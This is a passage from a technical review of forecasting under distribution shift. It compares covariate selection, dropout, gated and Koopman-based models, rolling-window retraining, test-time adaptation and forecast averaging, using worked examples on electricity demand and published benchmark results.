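In a new environment, the selector needs only a batch of covariate values, not target values. EACS can also average the models' forecasts with weights that depend on the summary.

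In the proxy example, the summary contains exactly the information the selector needs for some shifts. At the break-even point calculated earlier, where the extra noise in X has a variance of 2, the variance of X is 4 higher than that of C₂. The selector can learn a threshold like this without being given the formula.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on the simulated shifts described earlier. Over 60 test environments, its mean squared error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always including X and 3.38 for the cautious policy of always leaving X out and using only the known cause. EACS did about as well when the training disturbances were at most half as strong as those in the test. When no training environment contained a disturbance, it kept X and scored 2.42, the same as always including it. EACS did worse than always including X, with an error of 2.80 compared with 2.49, when there were only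 5 training environments for each kind of shift and the target was very noisy.

The simulations also included a *contextual predictor*, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary. Its error was 1.81, well below that of EACS, because it could reduce the weight of X gradually. But its error rose to 3.02 when the data contained eight irrelevant covariates, while that of EACS rose only to 2.15. It also did worse than EACS when the training disturbances were much weaker than the test disturbances, because it had to extrapolate its coefficients.

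The gains were smaller on real data. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather covariates, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Ordinary least squares had a mean squared error of 35.08, EACS 33.78 and the contextual predictor 30.37. ICP found no stable subset and could only predict the average, with an error of 47.44. Zuo and Wang trained on four of five blocks of days and tested on the fifth, so the training data often included days after the test block. The summary also used the whole day's weather, which a real forecaster would have to replace with a weather forecast.

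EACS fails when two shifts look the same in the covariates but call for different subsets. Suppose extra noise with a variance of 4 enters either the hidden cause C₁ or the proxy X. In both cases the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and nothing else about the covariates changes. The errors for a model that gives X a coefficient of 1/2 are:

| Source of the extra noise | Error with X | Error without X |
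|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause C₁ | 2.5 | 6 |
| Proxy X | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first case, X tracks something that has become more important to the target, and in the second, X has become noisier. Zuo and Wang acknowledge that no rule based only on the covariates can choose correctly in both cases, and their simulations confirm it. For the operator, larger swings in the gas price could come from a hidden driver of demand or from trouble in the gas market. Like any check on the covariates alone, EACS also misses changes in how the target responds to its causes.

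Some target values from the new conditions can show which candidate subset of covariates predicts best there. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues found that if the best subset's squared error is lower than the others' by Δ, the number of new observations needed is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates. No method can reliably use fewer. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new data may require a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ would quadruple the data needed instead of doubling it. These results assume independent observations, so an operator whose daily errors are correlated would need more.

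### Do causal predictors do better on real data?

If causal relationships carry over to new conditions, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy there. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income or hospital readmission, with separate domains for training and testing. They used published research to identify the features that almost certainly cause the outcome, and a broader set that arguably do.

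In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy in the new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally fell no more than the causal models' did. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. IRM, REx and three similar methods never beat an ordinary model trained on the arguable causes in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, and ICP identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 experiments on images, in which no method designed for new domains consistently beat ordinary training.

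The one odd result came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Removing the covariate for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so a causal covariate can still make predictions worse there.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that these datasets don't test the theory properly. They looked at three tasks in which the causal models did especially badly. Many of the features labelled as causes, including place of birth and race in the income data, had some of the largest changes in their relationship with the outcome, while for many of the other features that relationship hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables were interfering.

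They also ran a simulation in which y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is a causal feature and r is a group of other features. When s was 1 in both training and testing, the model with all the features did better than the model with only x. When s changed to −1 in testing, the model with only x did better. A complete reversal is a much larger change than necessary, because by the break-even rule, including r would make predictions worse once s fell below one half, if the features are uncorrelated. The simulation shows that stable features are safer than unstable ones, but not that causes are more stable than other features, because the features in r enter the equation for y just as x does.

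The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. In their own simulations, causal features predict better once the shift is strong enough. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training so often predicts better. The stable features usually can't be identified from the available data, and even when they can, they may predict poorly. The proxy example illustrates the second reason.

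None of the 16 tasks involves forecasting a time series, so the IRM results in the two forecasting papers are more direct evidence. Across the eight comparisons in the FOIL and ShifTS tables, adding IRM to RevIN lowered the error six times and raised it twice, never by more than about 5%. Those tests used equal segments of the training period as environments, which is probably the weakest way to apply the idea. Neither paper tests environments based on known events, such as pipeline closures.

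An operator who has such dates can first do a simpler check, which is to fit the same regression separately to the periods before, during and after each closure and compare the coefficients. If the gas price's coefficient fell below half its usual value in one of those periods, the operator has a specific reason to distrust it in the next closure. A coefficient that has never changed is reassuring only to the extent that the past closures were severe enough to change it.

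## Limiting how much a forecaster relies on its covariates

An operator who can't tell which relationships will last can keep every covariate but limit how much each one moves the forecast. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) explains the reason using classifiers, which are fragile when they put too much weight on a single input, particularly if sensors may fail or the inputs' distribution may change. The operator can impose the limit through training or through the model's design.

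### Dropping covariates at random during training

Exogenous dropout, which came up earlier as a cheap way to run a subset sweep, deletes whole covariates at random during training. For covariate k, the model receives

x̃_k = m_k·x_k/(1 − p)

where m_k is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each covariate has its own draw. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average input the same. After training, the model receives every covariate unaltered.

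Suppose that at some hour the temperature, gas price and wind speed are −1.4, 0.7 and 0.35, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that p = 0.3. If the draw deletes the gas price, the model receives −2, 0 and 0.5. The draw keeps all three covariates in 34% of training steps and deletes all three in about 3%.

In linear regression, as Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) showed in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, dropping inputs at random is equivalent to a ridge penalty on the standardised inputs. With plenty of data and one covariate of unit variance, a coefficient of β gives a training error, beyond the noise, of

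(b_tr − β)² + β²·p/(1 − p)

The β²·p/(1 − p) term comes from the random deletions. The total is lowest at β = (1 − p)·b_tr, so p = 0.3 shrinks a coefficient of 0.8 to 0.56. The table shows how this shrinkage changes the mean squared errors in the earlier break-even example.

| Coefficient in the test period | Ordinary training | Dropout, p = 0.3 | Without the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 2.44 |
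| 0.8 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 2.21 | 1.74 | 1.09 |

Dropout raises the error by 0.06 if the relationship holds and lowers it by 0.33 if the relationship vanishes. With dropout, the covariate does harm only if its coefficient falls below 35% of its training value, rather than below 50%. But the covariate still does harm if the relationship vanishes, and the model reacts too weakly to it if its effect grows.

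Dropout also spreads weight across correlated covariates. In the earlier pipeline example, a model that relied on the gas price alone overestimated demand by 1,500 megawatts after the closure. With p = 0.3, temperature and the gas price each end up with 41% of the full effect, which limits the overestimate to about 620 megawatts. However, the model then captures only 82% of the effect of an ordinary cold day.

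A neural network, however, may learn separate responses for when the gas price is present and when it is missing, and rely on the price as heavily as before when it is present. Dropout would then protect only against missing data, so the informative tests are those with covariates that are present but wrong.

An earlier method deletes single values instead of whole covariates. *FTimeXer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts emissions one hour ahead at three US sites. Deleting 30% of the covariate values during training reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 13%, and lower or higher rates helped less. The error fell another 2% to 3% when training also penalized differences between the forecasts with and without the deletions. According to the paper, the method suppresses spurious correlations, but the paper tests it only on an ordinary split by date and leaves distribution shift to future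 work. Deleting single values also does little to restrict the use of a slow-moving covariate, since the model can infer a missing gas price from the hours on either side.

### Testing dropout on damaged covariates

*Exogenous Dropout*, published in July 2026, compares five forecasters with and without the method. It covers electricity prices in five markets, the water level of a Chilean reservoir, and weather measurements from the German city of Jena. The models trained on intact data. In the test period, the covariates were either intact or damaged in one of three ways:

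- noise as large as the covariate's own standard deviation
- a shift in time of 3 to 24 steps
- the loss of every covariate

The table shows the results for electricity prices with p = 0.3. Each figure is the percentage difference in mean squared error from PatchTST, a forecaster trained on past prices alone. Each arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with dropout.

| Model | Intact | Noisy | Shifted in time | Missing |
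|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −27.5 → −26.1 | 32.2 → 3.4 | 24.8 → −7.9 | 23.7 → −4.3 |
| BoundEx | −16.5 → −11.9 | 28.9 → 11.3 | 1.3 → −1.4 | 28.3 → 3.6 |
| TimeXer | −17.9 → −17.3 | 34.3 → 25.1 | 19.0 → 7.1 | 27.5 → 13.2 |
| iTransformer | 15.5 → 9.9 | 61.9 → 31.4 | 60.8 → 30.5 | 51.9 → 35.2 |
| CrossLinear | 15.5 → 16.8 | 62.3 → 32.3 | 48.5 → 24.2 | 50.7 → 29.1 |

Dropout helped every model under every kind of covariate corruption. The gains with noisy and shifted covariates suggest that the networks learned more than how to handle missing ones.

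A figure below zero doesn't mean that the damaged covariates were useful, though, because PatchTST is a different forecaster. DAG beat PatchTST by 4.3% even with no covariates, so it made better use of past prices. Noisy covariates still harmed DAG, which did about 8% worse with them than with none.

The other two domains gave less consistent results. On the weather data, dropout made DAG worse when the covariates were shifted in time (from −19.3% to −12.8%). It also made iTransformer worse on intact data, although that model didn't train reliably there. On the reservoir data, DAG's error stayed below PatchTST's under all three kinds of damage even without dropout, and dropout lowered it by about another 3 percentage points.

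These tests give only indirect evidence about covariates that fail in the test period, because they corrupt the recorded values of the covariates but don't change how electricity prices respond to the true values. They don't include a correctly measured covariate whose effect has halved or reversed. The time shift comes closest, because the covariate's values look normal but no longer match the target. *Exogenous Dropout* lists distribution shift as future work.

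### Gates and bounds

Many researchers have instead tried to design models that limit their own reliance on covariates. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. At every time step, a small network in the TFT uses the inputs to compute a weight for each one, and the weights add up to one. The model also contains gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1 and can shut it off. Lim and colleagues intended the weights to remove noisy inputs that could make forecasts worse.

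The weights reflect only what was useful in training. Like any check on the covariates alone, they do not detect a later change in how demand responds to the gas price. In Neupane's study of households in Erbil, the suspect weather records harmed TFT and one other model the most.

BoundEx, which *Exogenous Dropout* presents as a test of the architectural approach, has a stronger safeguard. It first summarises the target's history as a vector h. The covariates then produce a multiplier γ and an offset β for each element of h, along with a gate g between 0 and 1. The model forecasts from

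(1 − g)·h + g·(γ·h + β)

The (1 − g)·h term is the *fallback*, which makes the forecast depend on the target's history alone if the gate closes completely. Because the last layer is linear, the forecast is a weighted average of the forecast from history alone and the forecast from the adjusted vector. If these are 1,000 and 1,200 megawatts, a gate of 0.25 gives 1,050. The gate scales the adjustment but doesn't cap it, since nothing limits γ and β, so an extreme covariate can still move the forecast a long way when the gate is half open.

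The gate was supposed to close when the covariates were damaged, but its value changed little. On electricity prices, with dropout, it averaged 0.73 for intact covariates, 0.66 for noisy ones, 0.73 for shifted ones and 0.60 when every covariate was missing. DAG has no such bound, yet when both models used dropout, it had lower errors than BoundEx under all three kinds of damage in all three domains. The paper concludes that robustness to damaged covariates doesn't require a bound.

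That conclusion is sound, but bounds can still be useful. Without dropout or the fallback, BoundEx's error on noisy electricity data was 81% above PatchTST's. The fallback alone reduced the gap to 29%, dropout alone reduced it to 26%, and both together reduced it to 11%. On the reservoir data, the fallback reduced the gap from 166% to 2%, while dropout alone reduced it only to 116%.

How the models handle bad covariates also explains little of DAG's lead over BoundEx, which comes mainly from forecasting better from past prices. With dropout, DAG led by 7.9 percentage points both when the electricity covariates were noisy and when there were none. The noisy covariates raised each model's error by 7% or 8% compared with using no covariates.

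The gate's failure is also specific to its design. BoundEx computes each covariate's gate from that covariate alone, so the gate cannot detect that the gas price and demand have stopped moving together. A gate that also received the model's recent errors might do better, but the experiments didn't include one.

### SLiDE

SLiDE, which Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026) presented in *SLiDE* in November, restricts how covariates can act instead of how much. It draws on Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system by a larger set of quantities that evolve linearly. The model keeps a vector of such quantities, its state z, and at each step of the forecast computes

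z_next = W·z + f(covariates at that step)

where W is a learned matrix and f a small neural network. Another network converts each state into a forecast of the target. To find the state at the start of the forecast, SLiDE runs the same calculation through the lookback, with the same W and f, and adds a term for each observed value of the target.

Suppose the state is a single number, W is 0.5 and the covariates add 2 at every step. Starting from 6, the next two states are 5 and 4.5. If a cold day adds an extra 1 at the first step, they are 6 and 5. The extra amount halves at each later step, whatever the starting state. SLiDE therefore can't easily learn that cold matters only after a particular sequence of past demand, the sort of pattern that may hold only in the training years. It also can't learn one response to cold for the lookback and another for the forecast.

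Pütz and colleagues tested the model on German electricity prices, among other data. On 93 of the 437 test days, the forecasts of demand or of wind and solar generation fell outside their training range. The table gives mean squared errors for SLiDE, two altered versions of it, and its three closest competitors.

| Model | Days in range | Days out of range |
|---|---|---|
| SLiDE | 0.156 | 0.278 |
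| GCGNet | 0.166 | 0.356 |
| TimeXer | 0.166 | 0.384 |
| TSMixer | 0.165 | 0.418 |
| SLiDE with a nonlinear update in place of W | 0.160 | 0.285 |
| SLiDE with an ordinary network reading the lookback | 0.165 | 0.342 |

SLiDE's error was 5% lower than the next-best model's on in-range days and more than 20% lower on out-of-range days. Most of the extra advantage on out-of-range days came from how it processes the lookback window. Replacing the linear update with a nonlinear one made little difference.

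The linear update mattered much more in a simulation of a mechanical system driven by an external force. In the familiar setting, the force was a random mixture of waves in both training and testing. In the shifted setting, the models were trained on a force that swept steadily through a band of frequencies and tested on the random mixture. The figures are mean absolute errors.

| Model | Familiar force | New kind of force |
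|---|---|---|
| SLiDE | 0.085 | 0.296 |
| With a nonlinear update | 0.035 | 0.741 |
| With covariate effects that depend on the state | 0.064 | 0.370 |
| With an ordinary network reading the lookback | 0.091 | 0.360 |
| TimeXer | 0.160 | 0.419 |

SLiDE's error with the new force was about 30% below that of TimeXer, the best competitor. The nonlinear update cut the error by more than half with the familiar force but made it 2.5 times as large with the new one. Anyone who compared the versions only on the familiar force would have chosen the nonlinear one, which had the largest error with the new force.

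This experiment changed the inputs but not the relationship, because the physical system was the same in both settings. SLiDE has no special protection against a relationship shift, because W and f would still contain the old response. The German results also don't show whether the covariates did harm on out-of-range days, because Pütz and colleagues didn't train SLiDE without covariates. The covariates probably helped, since SKOLR, a related model that can't use future covariates, had an error of 0.698 on those days.

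Pütz and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few tests with shifted inputs and that their design may suit only systems with roughly linear hidden dynamics. They add that missing, noisy or misaligned covariates feed directly into the state. When they added noise to the future covariates and retrained the models, SLiDE still had the lowest error on German prices, but its error rose by 12%, compared with 8% for TimeXer.

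An operator can make any forecaster rely less on one uncertain set of future covariates by running it on many possible sets and combining the results. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried this on wind power in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, using wind speeds that the models had predicted themselves. With a single predicted path of wind speeds, the foundation model TimesFM-3 produced 80% prediction intervals that contained only 26% of outcomes. With 100 sampled paths, the intervals contained 73%. Sampling many paths accounts for uncertainty about the wind, but not for a change in how power responds to it.

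### The cost when a covariate stays reliable

Every restriction reduces accuracy somewhat if the covariate would have remained useful, and the amount varies widely. With dropout at p = 0.3, DAG's mean squared error rose by about 2% on intact electricity data and 8% on the weather data, but fell slightly on the reservoir data. At p = 0.7, it rose by 8% on electricity and 22% on weather. BoundEx was more sensitive to dropout. Its error on intact electricity data rose by 6% at p = 0.3 and by 34% at p = 0.7, which left it less accurate than PatchTST.

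Whether dropout helps on average depends on how often the covariates are unreliable. For DAG on electricity prices, dropout made results 1.4 percentage points worse with intact covariates and 28.8 points better with noisy ones, so it helps on average if the covariates are noisy more than about 5% of the time. On the weather data, it made results 4.6 points worse with intact covariates and only 2 points better with noisy ones, so the covariates would have to be noisy more than about 70% of the time.

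SLiDE lost no accuracy on in-range German days, where it was the most accurate model. For grocery sales in Ecuador, its error was 1.5% above the best competitor's on in-range series (0.406 against 0.400), but clearly lower on the 60 of 1,579 series whose promotions went out of range (0.670 against 0.752). In the familiar mechanical setting, however, its error was more than twice that of its nonlinear version.

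In another experiment, Choi and colleagues measured the same trade-off under something close to a relationship shift. They simulated a target and a covariate that both followed a hidden, slowly changing quantity. In one condition, the covariate stayed reliable. In another, it was reliable throughout the lookback, but an unrelated series with the same statistical properties replaced it over the forecast period. The table gives mean absolute errors.

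| Foundation model | Without the covariate | Reliable covariate | Covariate fails in the forecast period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 1.259 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.797 | 0.580 | 1.271 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.796 | 0.585 | 1.232 |
| t0 | 0.808 | 0.599 | 1.151 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.802 | 0.694 | 0.865 |

When the covariate was unrelated to the target in the lookback too, all five models did about as well with it as without it. They could ignore a covariate that had been useless, but they had no way to tell from the inputs that a useful one was about to stop predicting the target. A simple linear model fitted to the same lookbacks failed in the same way, with an error of 1.206.

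CITRAS-FM benefited half as much as the other models from the reliable covariate and was harmed far less by the failing one. Chronos-2 has the lower average error if the covariate fails in fewer than about one forecast in five, and CITRAS-FM does if it fails more often. Choi and colleagues do not identify which features of the models' design or pretraining account for the difference.

Choosing the dropout rate is hard for the same reason. On validation data where the old relationship still holds, the linear example has an error of 1 + (0.8p)², which is lowest with no dropout. A real network may score best with a little dropout because it reduces overfitting, but that score doesn't show how much protection the operator needs. The operator could instead include a past pipeline closure in the validation data, or shift the gas price by several hours in part of the data. The best rate then depends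 on how much of the validation data these cases make up, so the operator has to guess how often the gas price will fail as a predictor.

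## Retraining, adapting and combining forecasts as conditions change

An operator who keeps updating the model has less need to guess how often the gas price will fail as a predictor. The methods below are meant to adjust forecasts as relationships change, whereas invariant learning is meant to find relationships that last. How well these methods work depends on how soon a change appears in the data and how much data a new estimate needs.

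### How far back the training data should go

Suppose a covariate's coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2 on a known date, with a noise variance of 1 as before. A model trained before the drop now has a mean squared error of 1.36, compared with 1.04 without the covariate. The operator therefore refits the model every day on a *rolling window*, a fixed number of the most recent days. If a share s of the window's n days comes from before the drop, the learned coefficient averages 0.2 + 0.6s, and the mean squared error is about

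1 + (0.6·s)² + 1/n

The middle term is the error added by outdated data, and the last is the error added by a noisy estimate. The table shows the resulting errors.

| Days since the drop | Using only those days | Last 100 days | Last 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

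A model fitted only to data from after the drop needs 25 days of it to match the covariate-free model. A model with a 100-day window takes about 10 weeks, and one with a 365-day window takes more than eight months. Until they catch up, the covariate makes their forecasts worse, even though the operator retrains them every day.

Throwing out old data can also be a mistake. If the coefficient had fallen only to 0.6, the old estimate would add 0.04 to the error, and an estimate from new data alone would add more than that for the first 25 days. Each extra covariate adds estimation noise, so a model with ten covariates needs about ten times as many days to reach the same precision. The operator also rarely knows when the change happened.

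Forecasts from several windows can be averaged to avoid choosing a single one. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, tried this with a linear model of electricity prices whose covariates included fuel prices and demand forecasts. The six windows were 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days long. The table gives root mean squared errors for Germany.

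| Training windows | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 728 days | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of six | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Average of all 673 from 56 to 728 days | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

Averaging forecasts across six windows cut the error by 13% to 18% in the first three years and by 5% in 2024. It also helped in Spain and usually in New England, though it raised New England's 2024 error by 3%. Averaging across all 673 windows mostly helped less, probably because few of them are short.

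### Monthly and yearly retraining

*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* compares a transformer retrained every month with the same transformer trained once a year. The models forecast hourly demand up to four days ahead, with weather and calendar covariates. Monthly retraining lowered the error on both datasets used for this comparison, and covariates lowered it on all three datasets in the benchmark. The table gives mean absolute errors for the transformer with covariates, retrained monthly on the first two datasets.

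| Data | Transformer | Repeating the last similar day | Benefit of covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid area of Baden-Württemberg, Germany | 143.6 MW | 355.3 MW | Large |
| 200 local feeders in the same state | 3.18 kW | 5.51 kW | Large |
| 287 customers in Portugal | 7.99% of average demand | 10.35% of average demand | Smaller |

The benchmark attributes much of the benefit in Germany to rooftop solar panels, which lower grid demand when the sun shines. As households install more panels, sunshine should have a growing effect on demand, and a model trained once a year would lag behind.

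Monthly retraining also gives the model more data, which helps even if conditions haven't changed. The feeder records cover only two years, so the training data roughly doubled during the test year. The grid area's records go back to 2015, so one more year adds little, and the gain there more likely comes from fresher data.

These results suggest caution when a test that trains a model only once finds a covariate harmful. In the worked example, the covariate raises the error from 1.04 to 1.36 if the operator never retrains the model, but retraining on a 100-day window makes it useful again after about 10 weeks. A subset sweep should therefore retrain its models as often as the operator will. Training once doesn't always make covariates harmful. The Portuguese models were trained on data up to March 2014, and covariates still improved their forecasts for August to December.

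The benchmark did not include a yearly model without covariates, so it does not show whether monthly retraining made any harmful covariate useful or only made useful covariates more useful.

### Updating coefficients every day

Retraining from scratch every day is slow for a neural network. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, instead carry the parameters over from one day to the next. Their model adds a linear part to a small neural network and uses fuel prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. They update it as follows:

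1. Fit the model to an initial window, with 60 passes through the data.
2. Forecast the next day's prices.
3. When new prices arrive, start from the current parameters and make 10 passes through a recent window, whose length they tune separately.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 every day.

The old coefficients fade gradually under this scheme. Suppose each daily update closes 5% of the gap between the current coefficient and the true one. After the true coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the model's coefficient takes 22 days to fall below 0.4, where the covariate starts to help again. Larger steps would adapt faster but fit more of the noise. When El Mahtout and Ziel updated on only the latest day, the mean absolute error rose from 12.39 to 27 euros per megawatt-hour, though they had tuned the other settings for a longer window.

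They also tested the method on German prices through the energy crisis. The table gives mean absolute errors in euros per megawatt-hour. The crisis period runs from September 2021 to mid-January 2023, and the test also covers about eight months before it and a year after.

| Model | Before | Crisis | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part plus network, updated daily | 6.19 | 24.81 | 12.27 |
| LEAR (linear) | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |
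| DNN (neural network) | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| GAM Online (sum of fitted curves) | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 |

All four models are refit daily, LEAR and DNN on the previous year of data. DNN's error was 6% higher than the new model's before the crisis, 20% higher during it and 45% higher afterwards. One explanation is that DNN's one-year window still contained crisis data for most of 2023.

The models differ in other ways too, so a fairer test is to remove the carried-over parameters from the new model and refit it from scratch each day. In 2023 and 2024, the best such version had an error of 12.78, only 3% above the 12.39 with daily updating, but it took 278 seconds to run instead of 39, so carrying parameters over mainly saves time. None of the versions left out the gas price, so the study can't show how the price's usefulness for forecasting changed as its coefficient collapsed after the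 crisis.

### Adapting a network to each forecast

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network shortly before each forecast. Its main difficulty is that a model forecasting seven days at once has to wait seven days for a complete new training example. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of this delay by comparing ordinary updating with a version, impossible in practice, that learns each outcome one step after the forecast. Errors were 107% higher on average with ordinary updating.

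This figure overstates the effect of drift because the impossible version trains on values that it then forecasts. With a horizon of 96 steps, it has already trained on 95 of the 96 values.

Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, tries to make up for the delay:

1. Update the forecaster on the latest complete example.
2. Use a small network to summarise that example and the current lookback window, and take the difference as an estimate of the drift between them.
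3. Use another network to turn this difference into multipliers for the forecaster's parameters.
4. Forecast with the rescaled parameters.

PROCEED learns to set the multipliers by training on shuffled historical data, which contain many artificial drifts. Zhao and Shen report that it lowered forecast errors by 21.9% on average. But they use only the first 20% of each series for initial training, so an adapted model also benefits from much more data than an unadapted one.

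Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) propose a more cautious method, SOLID, in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*. For each forecast, it finds earlier examples from a similar context, such as the same phase of a seasonal cycle, and uses them to retrain only the network's last layer for a few steps. Changing so few parameters limits the effect of noise in the small sample. A separate detector checks whether the model's training errors depend on the context. SOLID lowered errors by 8.7% to 15.1% on average where the detector found a strong dependence, and by 0.3% to 6.3% elsewhere. The detector can identify dependence only on contexts that occur in the training data.

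A later comparison found much less consistent gains. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* tests both methods alongside OneNet, which combines two forecasters and adjusts their weights and parameters after each error. The table gives the mean absolute errors of models trained on pre-pandemic data, for 24-week forecasts of influenza-like illness from 2021 onwards. OMPB is the paper's own method.

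| Forecaster | Not adapted | SOLID | OneNet | PROCEED | OMPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN (convolutional) | 4.54 | 1.74 | 6.71 | 1.85 | 1.27 |
| Autoformer (transformer) | 2.79 | 4.06 | 2.46 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| GPT4TS (built on a language model) | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 1.09 |

SOLID reduced TCN's error by more than half but made Autoformer's much worse. Across the paper's two kinds of shift and three horizons each, the three older methods raised the mean absolute error of GPT4TS, the model that had held up best without adaptation, in 17 of 18 comparisons. Adapting a model is therefore riskiest for operators when it still works fairly well.

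In the paper's main experiments, each outcome becomes available one step after the forecast, so slow feedback cannot explain these failures. In practice, the outcome of a forecast made 24 weeks ahead is known only 24 weeks later, which would make adaptation even harder.

OMPB leaves the forecaster unchanged and trains a small correction that a gate can shut off. Also updating GPT4TS's last layer raised the error of 48-week forecasts from 0.93 to 1.48. This supports small updates, though an independent test still needs to confirm OMPB's lead. None of these studies compares adapted models with and without covariates.

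### Choosing past data by relevance

A rolling window assumes that the most recent data are the most relevant, but a pipeline closure may resemble one from four years ago more than it resembles last month. The adaptive sampling method of Masserano and colleagues searches the whole history for useful periods:

1. Train a neural forecaster on windows drawn evenly from the history.
2. Set aside the most recent stretch, as long as one horizon, for validation.
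3. Try different probabilities of drawing training windows from each part of the past. For each set of probabilities, retrain one layer of the network and measure its error on the validation stretch.
4. Use the probabilities with the lowest error to produce the final model.

If the gas price has recently lost its effect, windows from an earlier closure should score well in step 3. This works only if the validation period already contains the new relationship, which Masserano and colleagues assume is the case.

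On five datasets, the method lowered a measure of probabilistic forecast error by 8.4% on average. Retraining the same layer on evenly drawn windows lowered it by 6.7%, so most of the gain came from the retraining itself. On taxi data, adaptive sampling raised the error from 0.279 to 0.286.

Serafin and Nitka's method, ARHNN, instead fits the linear model only to the past days whose recent prices, fuel costs and expected demand are closest to those of the day ahead. It averages forecasts based on different numbers of days. For Germany, its errors in the four years were 23.3, 41.9, 22.6 and 34.0, slightly lower than those from averaging six windows. It beat every fixed-window method in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year.

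ARHNN can't distinguish a freezing day now from one before heat pumps became common, so it may learn an outdated response of demand to cold. Adaptive sampling carries less of this risk because it evaluates past data by how well they help forecast recent demand.

### Deciding when to retrain

The simplest rule is to retrain on a schedule. The alternative is to wait for a sign of trouble, and Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare rules for doing so. They add up two costs:

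total cost = c·(number of retrainings) + e·(total error of the models in use)

Here c is the cost of one retraining and e is the cost of one unit of error. Common retraining triggers ignore both costs. ADWIN triggers retraining when the distribution of the inputs or outcomes changes, and FHDDM does so when the model's performance drops. Regol and colleagues found that such methods trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive.

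Their own rule fits a simple regression to the records of past models, including when each was trained and tested. It uses the regression to predict how the current model and a new one would perform, and weighs the expected saving from retraining against the cost, allowing for uncertainty. It had the lowest costs on seven datasets, but all were classification tasks.

A retraining trigger based only on the covariates misses changes in their relationship to the target. The operator could instead run a covariate-free model alongside the main one and compare their errors. This directly measures how much the covariates hurt accuracy, but it takes time. After the drop from 0.8 to 0.2, the daily difference in squared error averages 0.32 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the test statistic would typically take about 108 independent days to reach 2.

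By then, an operator who had retrained every day on the last 100 days would have had a useful covariate again for over a month. When retraining is quick, there is little reason to wait for proof before doing it. The benchmark's transformer took less than 12 minutes to train for the German grid area.

### Averaging a covariate model with another model

Another option is to combine forecasts, so that the operator depends less on any one model. Let two models have errors e₁ and e₂, which average zero, with variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation r. The error of the equal-weight average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. Squaring this and taking the mean gives a mean squared error of

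(v₁ + v₂ + 2·r·√(v₁·v₂))/4

If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the result is 0.9. If the errors are identical, averaging changes nothing.

If the covariate's effect vanishes, the covariate model has an error variance of 1.64 and the covariate-free model has one of 1.00. Their errors share the same noise, so the correlation between them is 0.78, and averaging the two forecasts gives an error variance of 1.16. The table gives other cases.

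| Coefficient in the test period | With the covariate | Average of the two | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

In the linear case, averaging a forecast that uses the covariate with one that doesn't halves the covariate's coefficient, just as dropout with p = 0.5 does. The average keeps three-quarters of the covariate's benefit if the relationship holds and incurs a quarter of the harm if it vanishes. An operator can average the forecasts without retraining either model.

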